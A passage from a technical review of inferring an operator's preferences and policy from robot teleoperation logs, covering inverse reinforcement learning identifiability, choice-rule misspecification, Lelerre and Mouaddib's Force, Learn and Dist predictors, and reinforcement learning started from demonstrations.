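2. The observer might therefore look for the simplest pair of planner and reward, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a planner that always returns the policy with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Each adds only a few lines to a program for the policy.
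4. The pair we would consider right is more complex, because it has to say which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. The policy doesn't contain that information.

If all four steps hold, a preference for simplicity leads the observer away from the right answer.

A goal and a sensible planner may describe behaviour far more compactly than a list of actions, but an absurd pair can contain the same compact program. It runs the sensible planner on the real goal to get the policy, then labels the result as the output of a planner with no goal.

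Choosing the simplest model also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best gives the same policy, and the model is only two minus signs longer. In the two-route example, the reversed model describes an operator who likes the dark cell and every move, but usually picks the route they like less. A learner that tried to satisfy those preferences would drive straight into the dark cell.

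The first three steps are solid, apart from one technicality. A program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the right pair takes a single symbol, but only if they already knew the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

The fourth step is a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. This suggests that a judgement about someone's mistakes depends on more than the facts of their behaviour. Most of the argument holds without this step, since simplicity would still not distinguish the right pair from its negative.

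### Three ways round the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that preferences can be inferred, since people do it every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which no amount of observation could supply. One such assumption is that a trained operator is nearly optimal. It rules out the operator who loves the dark and keeps failing to reach it, but not the one with a false belief about the exit, because that operator does well at nearly everything else.

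Another option is to use evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her hand is stronger. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explanations predict the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it computes its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The developers of an expert program that serves as the demonstrator may be able to make this kind of check, but an observer can only ask a human operator how they decide.

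It also helps to know something about the demonstrator's biases. An observer can learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer must know that this person is an optimist to infer which reward is larger.

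### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions an observer needs. They trained a neural network planner to reproduce the behaviour of simulated demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. Each type also had a version that chose actions by softmax. The observer saw 8,000 policies and assumed that a demonstrator planned the same way on every grid.

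In one version, the observer was given the rewards for 7,000 of the grids. It learned the planner from those grids and then inferred the rewards for the rest, much as Reddy and colleagues fitted beliefs on tasks with known goals. In the other version, it was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

They measured success by the reward a learner would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards:

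| What the observer assumed | Share of the possible reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is exactly optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator follows softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Known rewards on some grids | 89.5% |
| Near-optimality as a starting point only | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the near-optimal starting point, the observer learned rewards that were almost useless, yet it was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 63.6% with that starting point. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that an observer has found the right reward.

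Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by the successes, because the neural network planned imperfectly. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from under 90% to 98.1%. They conclude that the loss from imperfect planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the exact planner scored only 71.9%, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. A fairer conclusion would be that an exact planner does better when the observer has the noise level about right.

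The study's demonstrators were all simulated, and no teleoperation project has thousands of complete policies from one operator. Still, the study shows that a weak assumption of competence can be enough to make the inference work, even when nobody has described the demonstrator's biases in advance.

### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

Most observers don't learn a choice rule but assume one, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes rule *f*, while the demonstrator follows rule *g* with true reward $R^*$. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

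$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

Rule *f* is robust to *g* if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, both rewards have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst. These are their results when the observer has the right transition model and discount factor:

| Rule the observer assumes | When the optimal policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
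|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only if the demonstrator really is optimal and shows every optimal action | Never |
| Softmax choice with $Q^*$ | If the demonstrator takes the optimal actions most often in every state | Only if the demonstrator follows the same rule, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | In some other cases, with no simple description | Only if the demonstrator follows the same rule, with any β |

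The softmax result is useful for observing competent operators. An operator who takes the better route except for random slips doesn't follow softmax choice, so an observer that assumes softmax may get an estimate of *d* that is far off. But the operator takes the long route more often, so the observer correctly infers that it is better. An observer that assumes exact optimality sees the operator take both routes and infers that they are equally good.

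Maximum causal entropy does worse because it models demonstrators as favouring actions that leave them more choices. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the run, while another leads to a choice of four actions that each earn 0.5. With β = 1, the soft value of the second is 0.5 + ln 4 ≈ 1.89, so this demonstrator takes it more often even though the first earns more. If a real operator took the higher-earning action more often, an observer that assumed causal entropy could draw the wrong conclusion.

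None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition model, as potential shaping shows. With γ = 1, the runs also fit a bonus of 15.61 for entering the dark cell and a penalty of 21 for leaving it, since these add up to −5.39. If the real discount factor is 0.9, the penalty shrinks to 18.9 because it comes one step after the bonus. The short route then has a discounted return of −3.29 and the long one −3.44, so the learner wrongly takes the short route.

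That reward function is bizarre, and a prior that favours small rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate's standard is also strict, because any change in the set of optimal policies counts as a failure. They expect that a slightly wrong discount factor will usually give a similar set, and they left the question of how similar for later.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between reward functions to ask whether a choice rule that is nearly right gives a reward that is nearly right. The two-route example suggests that the answer depends on how rare the demonstrator's mistakes are. If the share of short runs falls from 20% to 19.1%, the estimate of *d* rises from 3.39 to 3.44, but if it falls from 1% to 0.1%, also a drop of 0.9 percentage points, the estimate rises from 6.6 to 8.9.

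More recent work looks for cases where the error stays small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose β differs from the one the observer assumes. The resulting loss is at most a constant times the square of the relative difference, so the bound is 0.01 times the constant for a 10% error in β and 0.25 times the constant for a 50% error. This again requires that the rewards be free to rescale together.

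An observer who assumes the wrong choice rule may get no warning of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the observer still gets a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the demonstrator's.

### Dislike or mistake?

Suppose the learner knows that the robot always leaves the dark cell on its first attempt. As before, if the operator dislikes the cell, taking the short route loses 1.39 per run. If the operator was instead wrong about the exit, copying the detour wastes 2 moves per run.

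A learner that considers only these two explanations should compare the expected losses. If *q* is the probability that the operator was mistaken, the detour is the better choice when

$$2q < 1.39\,(1 - q), \qquad \text{that is, when } q < 0.41$$

We can't estimate *q* from the ten runs because both explanations predict them equally well. We need other knowledge, such as how long the operator has driven this robot.

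The operator may also both dislike the cell and be wrong about the robot, since any combination with *d* + 1/*p* = 4.39 fits. The long route is right whenever *d* is above 2, which means a believed success rate above 0.42. An operator who thinks half the attempts to leave will fail, and also dislikes the cell by 2.39, is wrong about the robot but right to avoid the cell. To choose a route, the learner therefore doesn't need to know exactly how mistaken the operator was.

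Driving the robot through the dark cell wouldn't show which explanation is right. The robot would get out at the first attempt, which the learner had already established, and no sensor measures how much the operator minds it being there.

The observer could instead change what the operator believes, by showing them that the robot always gets out. Once they are convinced, *p* is 1 and only *d* is unknown. With β = 1, an operator who doesn't dislike the cell will take the short route in 88% of runs, while one with *d* = 3.39 will take it in 20%. Three short runs in a row would multiply the odds that the detour was a mistake by about 85.

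## Predicting an operator by correcting an optimal policy

A robot that patrols beside a teleoperated one has to predict where the other robot will go next, early enough to keep out of its way. This doesn't require working out whether the operator dislikes the dark cell or misunderstands it. Lelerre and Mouaddib call the teleoperated robot the leader and the autonomous one the follower. The follower predicts the leader's policy to compute its own best response, which may be to take the dark cell while the leader is in the lit corridor.

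The follower has a copy of the leader's MDP and sees every action the operator takes and what happens next. It first predicts that the operator will follow the optimal policy for that MDP. This policy gives an action for every state, so the follower has a prediction before the operator acts, even for places where the operator has never driven. In the two-route example, this prediction can be poor. Suppose *d* is 0 but the operator still avoids the dark cell, for reasons the designers left out of the MDP. The optimal policy takes the short route, so it would be wrong on eight of the ten runs.

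Lelerre and Mouaddib propose three ways to correct the prediction, which they call Force, Learn and Dist.

### Force: overwrite the action

Force remembers the operator's latest action in each state and predicts the same action there next time. In every other state it keeps the optimal action:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the latest action seen in } s & \text{if the operator has been there} \\ \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + V^*(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

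After one run along the long route, Force predicts the long route from the start cell. One careless run through the dark cell switches the prediction back. If the operator takes the long route with probability 0.8 each time, independently of earlier runs, the prediction is wrong whenever a run differs from the previous one, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. This improves on the uncorrected policy's 80% error rate, but always predicting the long route would be wrong only 20% of the time.

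Force also does not generalize to other places. After fifty detours around this dark cell, it still predicts that the operator will drive straight through the next dark cell.

### Learn: change the rewards

Learn assumes that a departure reveals what the operator likes. It describes each state by several variables, such as position and lighting, and keeps a bonus $b_i(v)$ for each value $v$ that variable $i$ can take. All the bonuses start at zero. The follower then goes through these steps:

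1. Look through the last *k* moves for actions that differ from the prediction.
2. For each one, take every state $s'$ that the operator's action could have led to. For each variable, add $c$ times the probability of reaching $s'$ to the bonus for the value the variable has there.
3. Do the same for the action the follower had predicted, but subtract.
4. Add the bonuses to the reward function and solve the MDP again:

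$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \sum_i b_i(x_i(s'))$$

Here $x_i(s')$ is the value of variable $i$ in state $s'$. If the expected and actual outcomes are both certain and share a value, the addition and subtraction cancel, so only differences between the outcomes affect the rewards.

The two-route example shows how this can change a plan, though this calculation is not from Lelerre and Mouaddib's paper. It assumes that bonuses depend only on lighting, that *c* is 3, as in their experiments, and that the goal counts as lit. On the first long run, the operator enters a lit cell when the follower expected a dark one, so lit cells gain a bonus of 3 and dark cells lose 3. With the usual penalty of 1 per move, each move into a lit cell now earns −1 + 3 = 2, and the move into the dark cell earns −4. The long route is worth 8 and the short route −2, so Learn correctly switches its prediction. Unlike Force,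 it would also predict detours around dark cells elsewhere.

This works only because the robot in the example has to keep to its route. If it can turn back, it can collect a reward of 2 per move by going back and forth in the lit corridor indefinitely. Lelerre and Mouaddib's Bellman equation has no discount factor, so this behaviour has no finite value and value iteration never converges. Discounting makes the value finite, but with γ = 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with about 6.9 for driving to the goal, so the follower would wrongly predict that the operator never reaches the goal.

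A smaller *c* would help, because any value between 0.5 and 1 switches the prediction after one departure but still leaves every move with a net penalty. But the bonuses add up, so a second departure towards the light elsewhere on the map would again give wandering a net reward. Lelerre and Mouaddib advise choosing *c* with the size of the rewards in mind, so the problem may not have arisen in their own tests.

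### Dist: change the rewards nearby

Learn can also spread a correction too widely. If the variables include the robot's row and column, one unexpected move into column 7 makes every cell in that column more attractive.

Dist applies the bonuses only to states within a threshold distance δ of those that the predicted and observed actions lead to. The distance between two states is the number of variables in which they differ. With δ = 0, the bonuses apply only to the resulting states themselves.

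In the two-route example with δ = 0, the first cell of the lit corridor gains 3 and the dark cell loses 3. The long route is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 and the short one −5, so the prediction correctly switches to the long route. But a robot that can turn back still gains 2 by entering the corridor and loses only 1 by stepping out, so it can keep gaining reward by repeating these two moves forever.

### Fifty missions with simulated operators

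Lelerre and Mouaddib tested the methods on simulated surveillance missions, in areas that ranged from very bright to dark. The robot had to use the right sensor for the light. Indoor maps restricted its movement, while outdoor maps were open and gave it many more possible next states. Actions had deterministic outcomes in some tests and random outcomes in others.

Lelerre and Mouaddib also simulated the operators. To create a preference, they fixed the action in certain states so that the operator followed or avoided a path, and computed the optimal policy for the other states. To create hesitation, they had the operator choose at random between two actions in some states. They ran each mission 50 times and counted the wrong predictions in each run.

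For comparison, they adapted TAMER&RL, which combines reinforcement learning with signals of approval or disapproval from a human trainer. In their version, the algorithm received a reward for each action the operator chose. They rated how well each method learned the operator's policy:

| Map and outcomes | Hesitation | Force | Learn | Dist | TAMER&RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, certain | None | Quickly | Quickly | Slowly | Slowly |
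| Indoor, certain | 30% | Quickly | Quickly | Slowly | Slowly |
| Indoor, random | None | Quickly | Quickly | Quickly | Poorly |
| Indoor, random | 30% | Quickly | Slowly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Outdoor, certain | None | Quickly | Poorly | Quickly | Slowly |
| Outdoor, certain | 30% | Quickly | Poorly | Poorly | Slowly |
| Outdoor, random | None | Quickly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Outdoor, random | 30% | Quickly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

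Most of the underlying results appear only as graphs of errors per run, and the last row has no graph. In the easiest indoor test, Force, Learn and Dist all ended with no errors, while TAMER&RL kept making one error per run. TAMER&RL also made many errors at the beginning because it had no initial prediction.

Outdoors, Learn made more errors than the uncorrected optimal policy. Lelerre and Mouaddib attribute this to the large number of reachable states, since a change to the rewards across the whole map can alter the predicted policy almost anywhere. Dist also made more errors than the optimal policy when the operator hesitated. When the operator didn't hesitate and outcomes were certain, it did so only if δ was 0.

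Force did well throughout, but the test suited it. The simulated operators had fixed actions in some states and acted optimally in the others, which is almost exactly the kind of policy that Force predicts. An operator who disliked darkness wherever it occurred would have been a better test of Learn's strength, particularly on a new map. In the indoor test with random outcomes and hesitation, every method began making errors again between runs 35 and 40, when the robot reached many new states, because remembering past actions doesn't help in states the operator has never visited.

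Lelerre and Mouaddib also point out that their simulated operators accounted for their own hesitation when planning, whereas real operators don't know in advance when they will hesitate. They may also hesitate less as they gain experience.

The experiments measured predictions but not coordination, so they don't show how much a follower would gain from the predictions. The group also planned to use real robots. In a three-year project that Mouaddib coordinated from September 2014, autonomous robots were to patrol with soldiers and teleoperated robots whose strategies they didn't know, according to the French research agency ANR's summary, *Heterogeneous Decision-Theoretic Autonomous Fleet of Operators and Robots*. The 2016 paper leaves the test with a professional operator for later.

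### Estimating the policy without a goal

A follower often needs a probability, not just the most likely action. Suppose it must either enter the dark cell now or wait for the operator to pass. Waiting has a penalty of 3, and meeting the operator's robot in the cell has a penalty of 20. After a long run, Force predicts another long run, so the follower goes ahead. But if the operator takes the short route one time in five, going ahead has an expected penalty of 4, so the follower should have waited.

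Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, estimate such probabilities without assuming that the demonstrator is optimal, or even nearly so. Their observer knows the states, the actions and the transition model, but uses no reward function. For each state it starts with α imaginary counts of every action and adds the real ones. If it can see the actions, its predicted probability is

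$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + \alpha}{N(s) + \alpha |A|}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of recorded choices in state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is how many of them were action $a$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. With α = 1, the ten runs give the long route a probability of 9/12 = 0.75. The method also shows how uncertain this estimate is, with a 95% range from 0.48 to 0.94.

The observer doesn't have to see the actions. It can guess the action at each step, then repeatedly redraw each guess with probability proportional to

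$$T(s' \mid s, a) \times \big(\text{other guesses of } a \text{ in state } s + \alpha\big)$$

An action is therefore a likely guess if it would produce the observed movement and the demonstrator seems to choose it often in that state. After many rounds, the observer averages the policies that these guesses imply. The observer has to know the transition model $T$, because otherwise it could explain any movement by changing $T$ instead of the policy.

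Counting alone gives every action the same probability in a state the demonstrator hasn't visited. Šošić and colleagues address this by letting nearby states share a policy. In their best-performing version, each state links to itself or to another state, with closer states more likely to be chosen, and states joined by links form a group with the same action probabilities. The data determine the number of groups. Dist also uses an observation in one state to predict behaviour in similar states, but does so by changing the rewards and planning again.

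They compared this version with maximum margin and maximum entropy IRL on a grid of 441 cells. In one test, the demonstrator circled the centre, choosing at random among the best direction and the two next to it. The new method captured this behaviour, but neither IRL method did, because a simple reward for being in certain cells gives an agent no reason to keep circling. A reward that depended on actions as well as states might have helped the IRL methods.

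In another test, the demonstrator was optimal for a few scattered rewards. Maximum margin IRL made the best predictions from small amounts of data, but methods that ignored rewards did better with more data. This supports starting with an optimal policy when the operator is close to optimal, since a follower has little data at first. When the transition model was distorted, Šošić and colleagues' method was less affected than the IRL methods because it uses the model one step at a time, so errors don't accumulate as they do in a long plan.

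A follower could combine the two approaches by using the optimal policy to set the imaginary counts. With *d* = 0 and β = 1, softmax choice gives the short route a probability of 88%. If the follower gives this prediction the weight of five earlier runs, it starts with 4.4 short runs and 0.6 long ones. It would then predict the long route after four long runs in a row, whereas Force does so after one. After the ten recorded runs, it would give the long route a probability of 57%. Neither paper tests this combination.

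The grouping method is awkward for live prediction on a large map because adding a new state can change the estimates for old ones. When the robot goes somewhere new, the observer has to repeat the whole sampling procedure, whereas with Force it has to change only one entry.

### Later work from the same group

dblp's *Laurent Jeanpierre*, a publication list, includes a 2017 paper by Lelerre, Mouaddib and Jeanpierre on robust inverse planning for estimating the policies of semi-autonomous agents. Lelerre (2018), in *Processus Décisionnels de Markov pour l'autonomie ajustable et l'interaction hétérogène*, made the interaction between autonomous and piloted robots the subject of a doctoral thesis. Mouaddib and Jeanpierre went on to publish on MDPs with human advice and on when a robot should ask for support.

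*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes the operator's engagement and who has the initiative in the planning problem. It doesn't try to infer what the operator intends. The problem is still an ordinary MDP that value iteration can solve. For example, if snow on a bridge means that a human has to drive the robot across, the robot can plan ahead for whether the operator will still be paying attention when it gets there. Depending on that, it may ask for confirmation, wait or carry on alone. The framework covers one human and one robot, so it doesn't yet address a follower that watches somebody else's robot.

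### Predicting operators in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems get their first prediction from a camera, because nobody has written down an MDP for an arbitrary table of objects. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) finds the places a robot's gripper could grasp and gives each one a probability. As the arm moves, it raises the probability of places that fit the arm's approach and lowers the probability of the others.

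They tested this on recordings of a real arm doing jobs such as making tea and fetching medicine. The system identified the correct set of grasp candidates in all 20 manipulation steps. It took 3.7 seconds on average to reach a confident prediction, with 49.6 seconds left before the first attempt to grasp. The conditions were favourable, since a single operator held the arm still for 10 seconds before each step and moved it under conservative speed limits. An earlier study of the same system in simulation, *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), had five participants and 25 trials, and also covered driving to the right area.

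Knowing which object an operator will use next is often not enough to predict what they will do afterwards. Someone who picks up an apple may be about to put it on a plate or hand it to a person. *Casper* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer the intended skill and object, then performs the skill from a fixed library. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) predicts both the current action and its goal in ordinary words. Its model, VIM, takes a few camera frames and a list of the steps the operator has completed as input.

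They fine-tuned VIM on recordings from 5,500 episodes and tested it on 550 others. Its descriptions of the goal scored 0.821 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.554 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Luna. When the descriptions of both the action and the goal were absent from the training data, VIM still scored 0.717. A sentence that names the wrong object can still be quite similar to the right one, so these scores are not percentages of correct predictions.

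Jia and colleagues also have a vision-language-action model finish the job once the operator has seen and approved the predicted goal. Over five tasks with a real arm, people spent 39.8% less time driving the arm than with GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, although each model had only five trials per task. Asking for approval lets the operator catch a wrong prediction before the robot acts on it, but it would be impractical for a follower on patrol to ask a busy operator to approve its forecast at every junction.

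Researchers differ on whether to develop the prediction separately from the robot's response. Kenny and colleagues keep it separate so that different assistance systems can use it. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) optimises the estimate of the user's intent together with the policy for helping. This makes sense when some prediction errors matter more than others, as with the follower that might meet the operator in the dark cell.

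Force, Learn and Dist all predict the leader's next action without considering what the follower is about to do. Real operators can see the other robots and may react to them. *Before We Act* (2026) trains each robot in a team to predict how its teammates will respond to each action it might take. For each candidate action, the method compares what happens when the teammates adapt with what happens when they replay their planned commands. The difference shows whether their adaptation helps or hurts the team. A follower that parks at the entrance to the lit corridor needs this kind of prediction, because the ten recorded runs show only what the operator does when the corridor is empty.

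## Starting a reinforcement learner from the estimate

A learner that takes over the controls can start from a partly wrong estimate and improve through reinforcement learning, which adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. How much the estimate helps depends on which part of it the learner starts from.

### What to initialise

Researchers have tried four starting points. With a transition model, the learner can plan before it moves, and the model stays useful if the goal changes. A value function rates each state, but the learner still needs a transition model to work out which action leads to a better state. A Q-function rates the actions in each state, so the learner can act without a model, but the operator's log contains no evidence about actions the operator never took. A policy can control the robot immediately, but it doesn't include how good each action is, so the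 learner has to find that out before it can improve.

An observer that has estimated the whole decision problem already has the transition model, and can compute the other three by solving the problem. If the estimate is wrong, the direction of the error matters. Suppose the observer in the two-route example settled on *d* = 3.39, so the learner starts with a value of −4 for the long route and −5.39 for the short one, but the dark cell really has no penalty. A learner that always takes the route with the higher value will never enter the dark cell and correct the error. If it tosses a coin to choose a route on one run in ten, it enters the dark cell about once in 20 runs. With a learning rate of 0.2, each visit moves the short route's value a fifth of the way towards the observed return, so the learner comes to prefer the short route after three visits, or about 60 runs.

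The opposite error disappears much faster. A learner that starts with *d* = 0 when the penalty is 3.39 takes the short route four times and then switches to the long one. Optimistic errors lead the learner to the evidence that corrects them, though on a real robot more than one try may be unacceptable.

In both cases, the learner receives the real penalty whenever it enters the cell. If it calculated its rewards from the inferred *d* instead, more driving would not correct a wrong value. An estimate of the operator's preferences is therefore much safer as a starting point than as the reward function for the rest of training.

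### Pendulums and poles

In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal (1996) compared the four starting points on simulated tasks. In one, the learner had to swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner had to pump it back and forth without building up too much speed. A teacher provided five successful attempts. The learner received a reward at every step and practised in 60-second trials.

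Starting with the teacher's policy gave the learner an immediate advantage, because it could already pump the pendulum. But it then took as long as one starting from scratch to learn to stop the pendulum at the top. Starting with a transition model fitted to the demonstrations didn't speed up learning, and neither did starting with a value function. Five runs covered too little of the state space for the learner to estimate the values.

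The model became useful once Schaal let the learner practise in it, adding five simulated trials after each real one. A learner that started with a model from the demonstrations then needed only two or three real trials to swing the pendulum up and balance it. Simulated practice also made a learner without demonstrations much faster, so the demonstrations explain only part of the speedup.

Demonstrations helped in more ways on an easier task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Near the upright position, the dynamics are almost linear and the penalty is quadratic, so the Q-function is quadratic too. With four state variables and one command, 15 numbers determine it, and a 30-second demonstration contains enough data to get started. One learner copied the teacher's control rule by regression and improved it with Q-learning. After about 120 seconds of balancing, its policy was practically optimal,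 and it never dropped the pole. It reacted more than four times as strongly to the pole's angle as the teacher had. Unlike a learner that plans with a fitted model, this method needs a first policy that keeps the pole up.

That difference mattered when Schaal moved to a real robot arm. A person balanced a pole by hand for 30 seconds in front of the robot's cameras. The camera images arrived about 120 milliseconds late, and the arm did not carry out commands exactly. People also balance poles partly from memory, which cameras don't record, so a control rule copied from such a demonstration can easily fail to keep the pole up. The pole's motion was easier to learn, since a pole falls the same way whoever is holding it. With a model of that motion, the robot learned to balance in a single trial, compared with 10 to 20 trials without a demonstration. It did so with physically different poles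 and with demonstrations from various people in the laboratory.

Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, used a robot arm for the pendulum task and followed the indirect route almost completely. The robot inferred a reward function from the demonstration, learned a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, and used both to compute a policy. It could not do the task just by copying the demonstrated motion, but it learned the task quickly by planning.

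Atkeson and Schaal supplemented the planning with a component that learned directly from the results of attempts, without a model, to compensate for errors in the model's form and for slow model learning. In a related paper, Atkeson found that planners that follow a newly learned model exactly often struggle to find a reasonable plan. Planners that could violate the model slightly to improve the planning objective often did better. A learner should therefore treat its transition model as approximate during its first few trials.

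### Watching first, then driving

Planning requires a model that is good enough to plan with. Smart and Kaelbling (2002), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, started from the Q-function instead. They used Q-learning, which updates the value of an action each time somebody takes it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed and α is the learning rate.

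They gave rewards only for important events, such as 10 for reaching the end of a corridor and 0 for everything else. Such rewards are easy to specify, but a robot that knows nothing has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the end by steering more or less at random.

Smart and Kaelbling split learning into two phases. In the first, either a simple program or a person with a joystick drives the robot, while the learner observes the states, actions and rewards and updates its Q-function. In the second, the learner drives the robot and continues updating the Q-function. The person's job is to take the robot to where the rewards are. Smart and Kaelbling stress that the learner isn't meant to reproduce the demonstrated paths.

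They tested this on a wheeled robot with a laser range-finder. The learner controlled only the steering, and every five runs they measured how many steps it needed from ten fixed starting positions. In one corridor, a simple program drove the first 30 runs, and they changed its steering strength from run to run for variety. By then the learner's policy was better than the program's best run. When the learner took over, its performance got worse, then recovered. After 35 runs of its own, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the researchers achieved with a joystick.

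In a longer corridor, a person drove the robot from the start, "quite sloppily". The robot reached the end each time, but often by a path far from the shortest. The learner improved faster than it had with the program, because human driving was more varied. Its performance again dipped slightly after handover, then matched the best that one person could do, which is a modest standard. In both corridors, the learner ended up significantly better than any run it had watched.

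The third task was to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, with a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for a collision. Almost reaching the goal earned nothing, and the robot could drive past it and be unable to recover. The learner could not reach the goal from any of the ten test positions until it had observed 15 joystick runs, but soon afterwards it could do so from all of them. It eventually matched the best human driving.

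Each of these experiments took about two hours of training. To see how much time the demonstrations had saved, Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that steered at random down a 10-metre corridor. Even with the most favourable steering limits, it needed slightly more than two hours just to reach the reward once. They also simulated the goal task without an obstacle, starting the robot 3 metres from the goal and pointing straight at it. Only 18.7% of runs reached the goal within a simulated week, and those took six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery would last. Random steering is a weak baseline, as they concede, but a sparse reward gives a new learner little information for steering any better.

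### The dip after handover

Smart and Kaelbling saw performance drop in many tasks after the learner took control. The robot's experiences are fairly predictable while somebody else drives, but the learner gets into more unfamiliar situations and needs time to learn from them.

The two-route example suggests one way this happens. A learner's wrong belief that the dark cell has no penalty does no harm while the operator drives, but watching can't reveal the error, so the learner has to discover it by driving. In its first four runs at the controls, it takes the short route and gets −5.39 each time, compared with an average of about −4.28 for the operator. It then changes to the long route and gets −4.

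Smart and Kaelbling left open how to decide when to hand over. Handing over later may not avoid the dip, since more runs by the same operator may add no information about the situations the learner will get itself into.

### Why sloppy driving can be good enough

Q-learning is off-policy, so the operator's choices don't affect the values eventually learned, provided they cover enough of the states and actions. In the update above, $r$ and $s'$ describe what happened to the robot. The maximum is calculated as if the best available action came next, whatever the operator did.

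If *d* is 0, the ten runs show that the long route is worth −4 and the short one −2. The learner takes the short route, although the operator chose it only twice. In Q-learning, the operator's preference for the long route only gives the learner more data about it, so the learner needs no choice rule, and it doesn't matter whether the operator was careless, biased or mistaken about the robot.

This tolerance is limited, because Q-learning needs coverage as much as a transition model does. The demonstrator must also sometimes reach a reward while driving, as the 15 runs in the obstacle task show.

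The larger limitation is that somebody has to supply the rewards. A robot can detect that it has reached the end of a corridor or hit something, but not that the operator hates losing the picture. If the penalty of 3.39 exists only in the operator's mind, the log records a reward of −2 for the short route, and the learner will take that route even though it loses the picture. Off-policy learning tolerates a poor demonstrator because it learns from the recorded rewards and doesn't try to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

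### Keeping a head start without getting stuck

A learner with a demonstrated policy has to rely on it at first and depart from it later. Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, tried three ways to do this in a method called human-agent transfer. They used a simulated football drill in which three players try to keep the ball from two others. A person told the player with the ball when to hold it and when to pass, for 20 episodes that lasted less than three minutes in total. A program then summarised these choices in four rules, which predicted the person's action about 87% of the time.

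The learner used the rules in one of these ways:

- **Value bonus:** it added 10 to the Q-value of whatever action the rules suggested. This amounts to changing the starting values of Q, so later experience can override it.
- **Extra action:** it could choose "do what the rules suggest" as if this were one more action, and learn when that was worthwhile.
- **Probabilistic policy reuse:** it followed the rules with a certain probability, which shrank over time.

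The value-bonus and extra-action learners also had to follow the rules for the first 100 episodes. The table compares all three methods with a learner that had no demonstrations. The person had kept the ball for 10.4 seconds on average.

| Method | Simulated hours until episodes lasted 14 seconds | Average episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 13.5 | 14.3 seconds |
| Value bonus | 10.1 | 15.1 seconds |
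| Extra action | 8.6 | 16.0 seconds |
| Probabilistic policy reuse | 7.9 | 15.2 seconds |

Most of the benefit was speed. Only the extra-action learner finished significantly better than the one without demonstrations.

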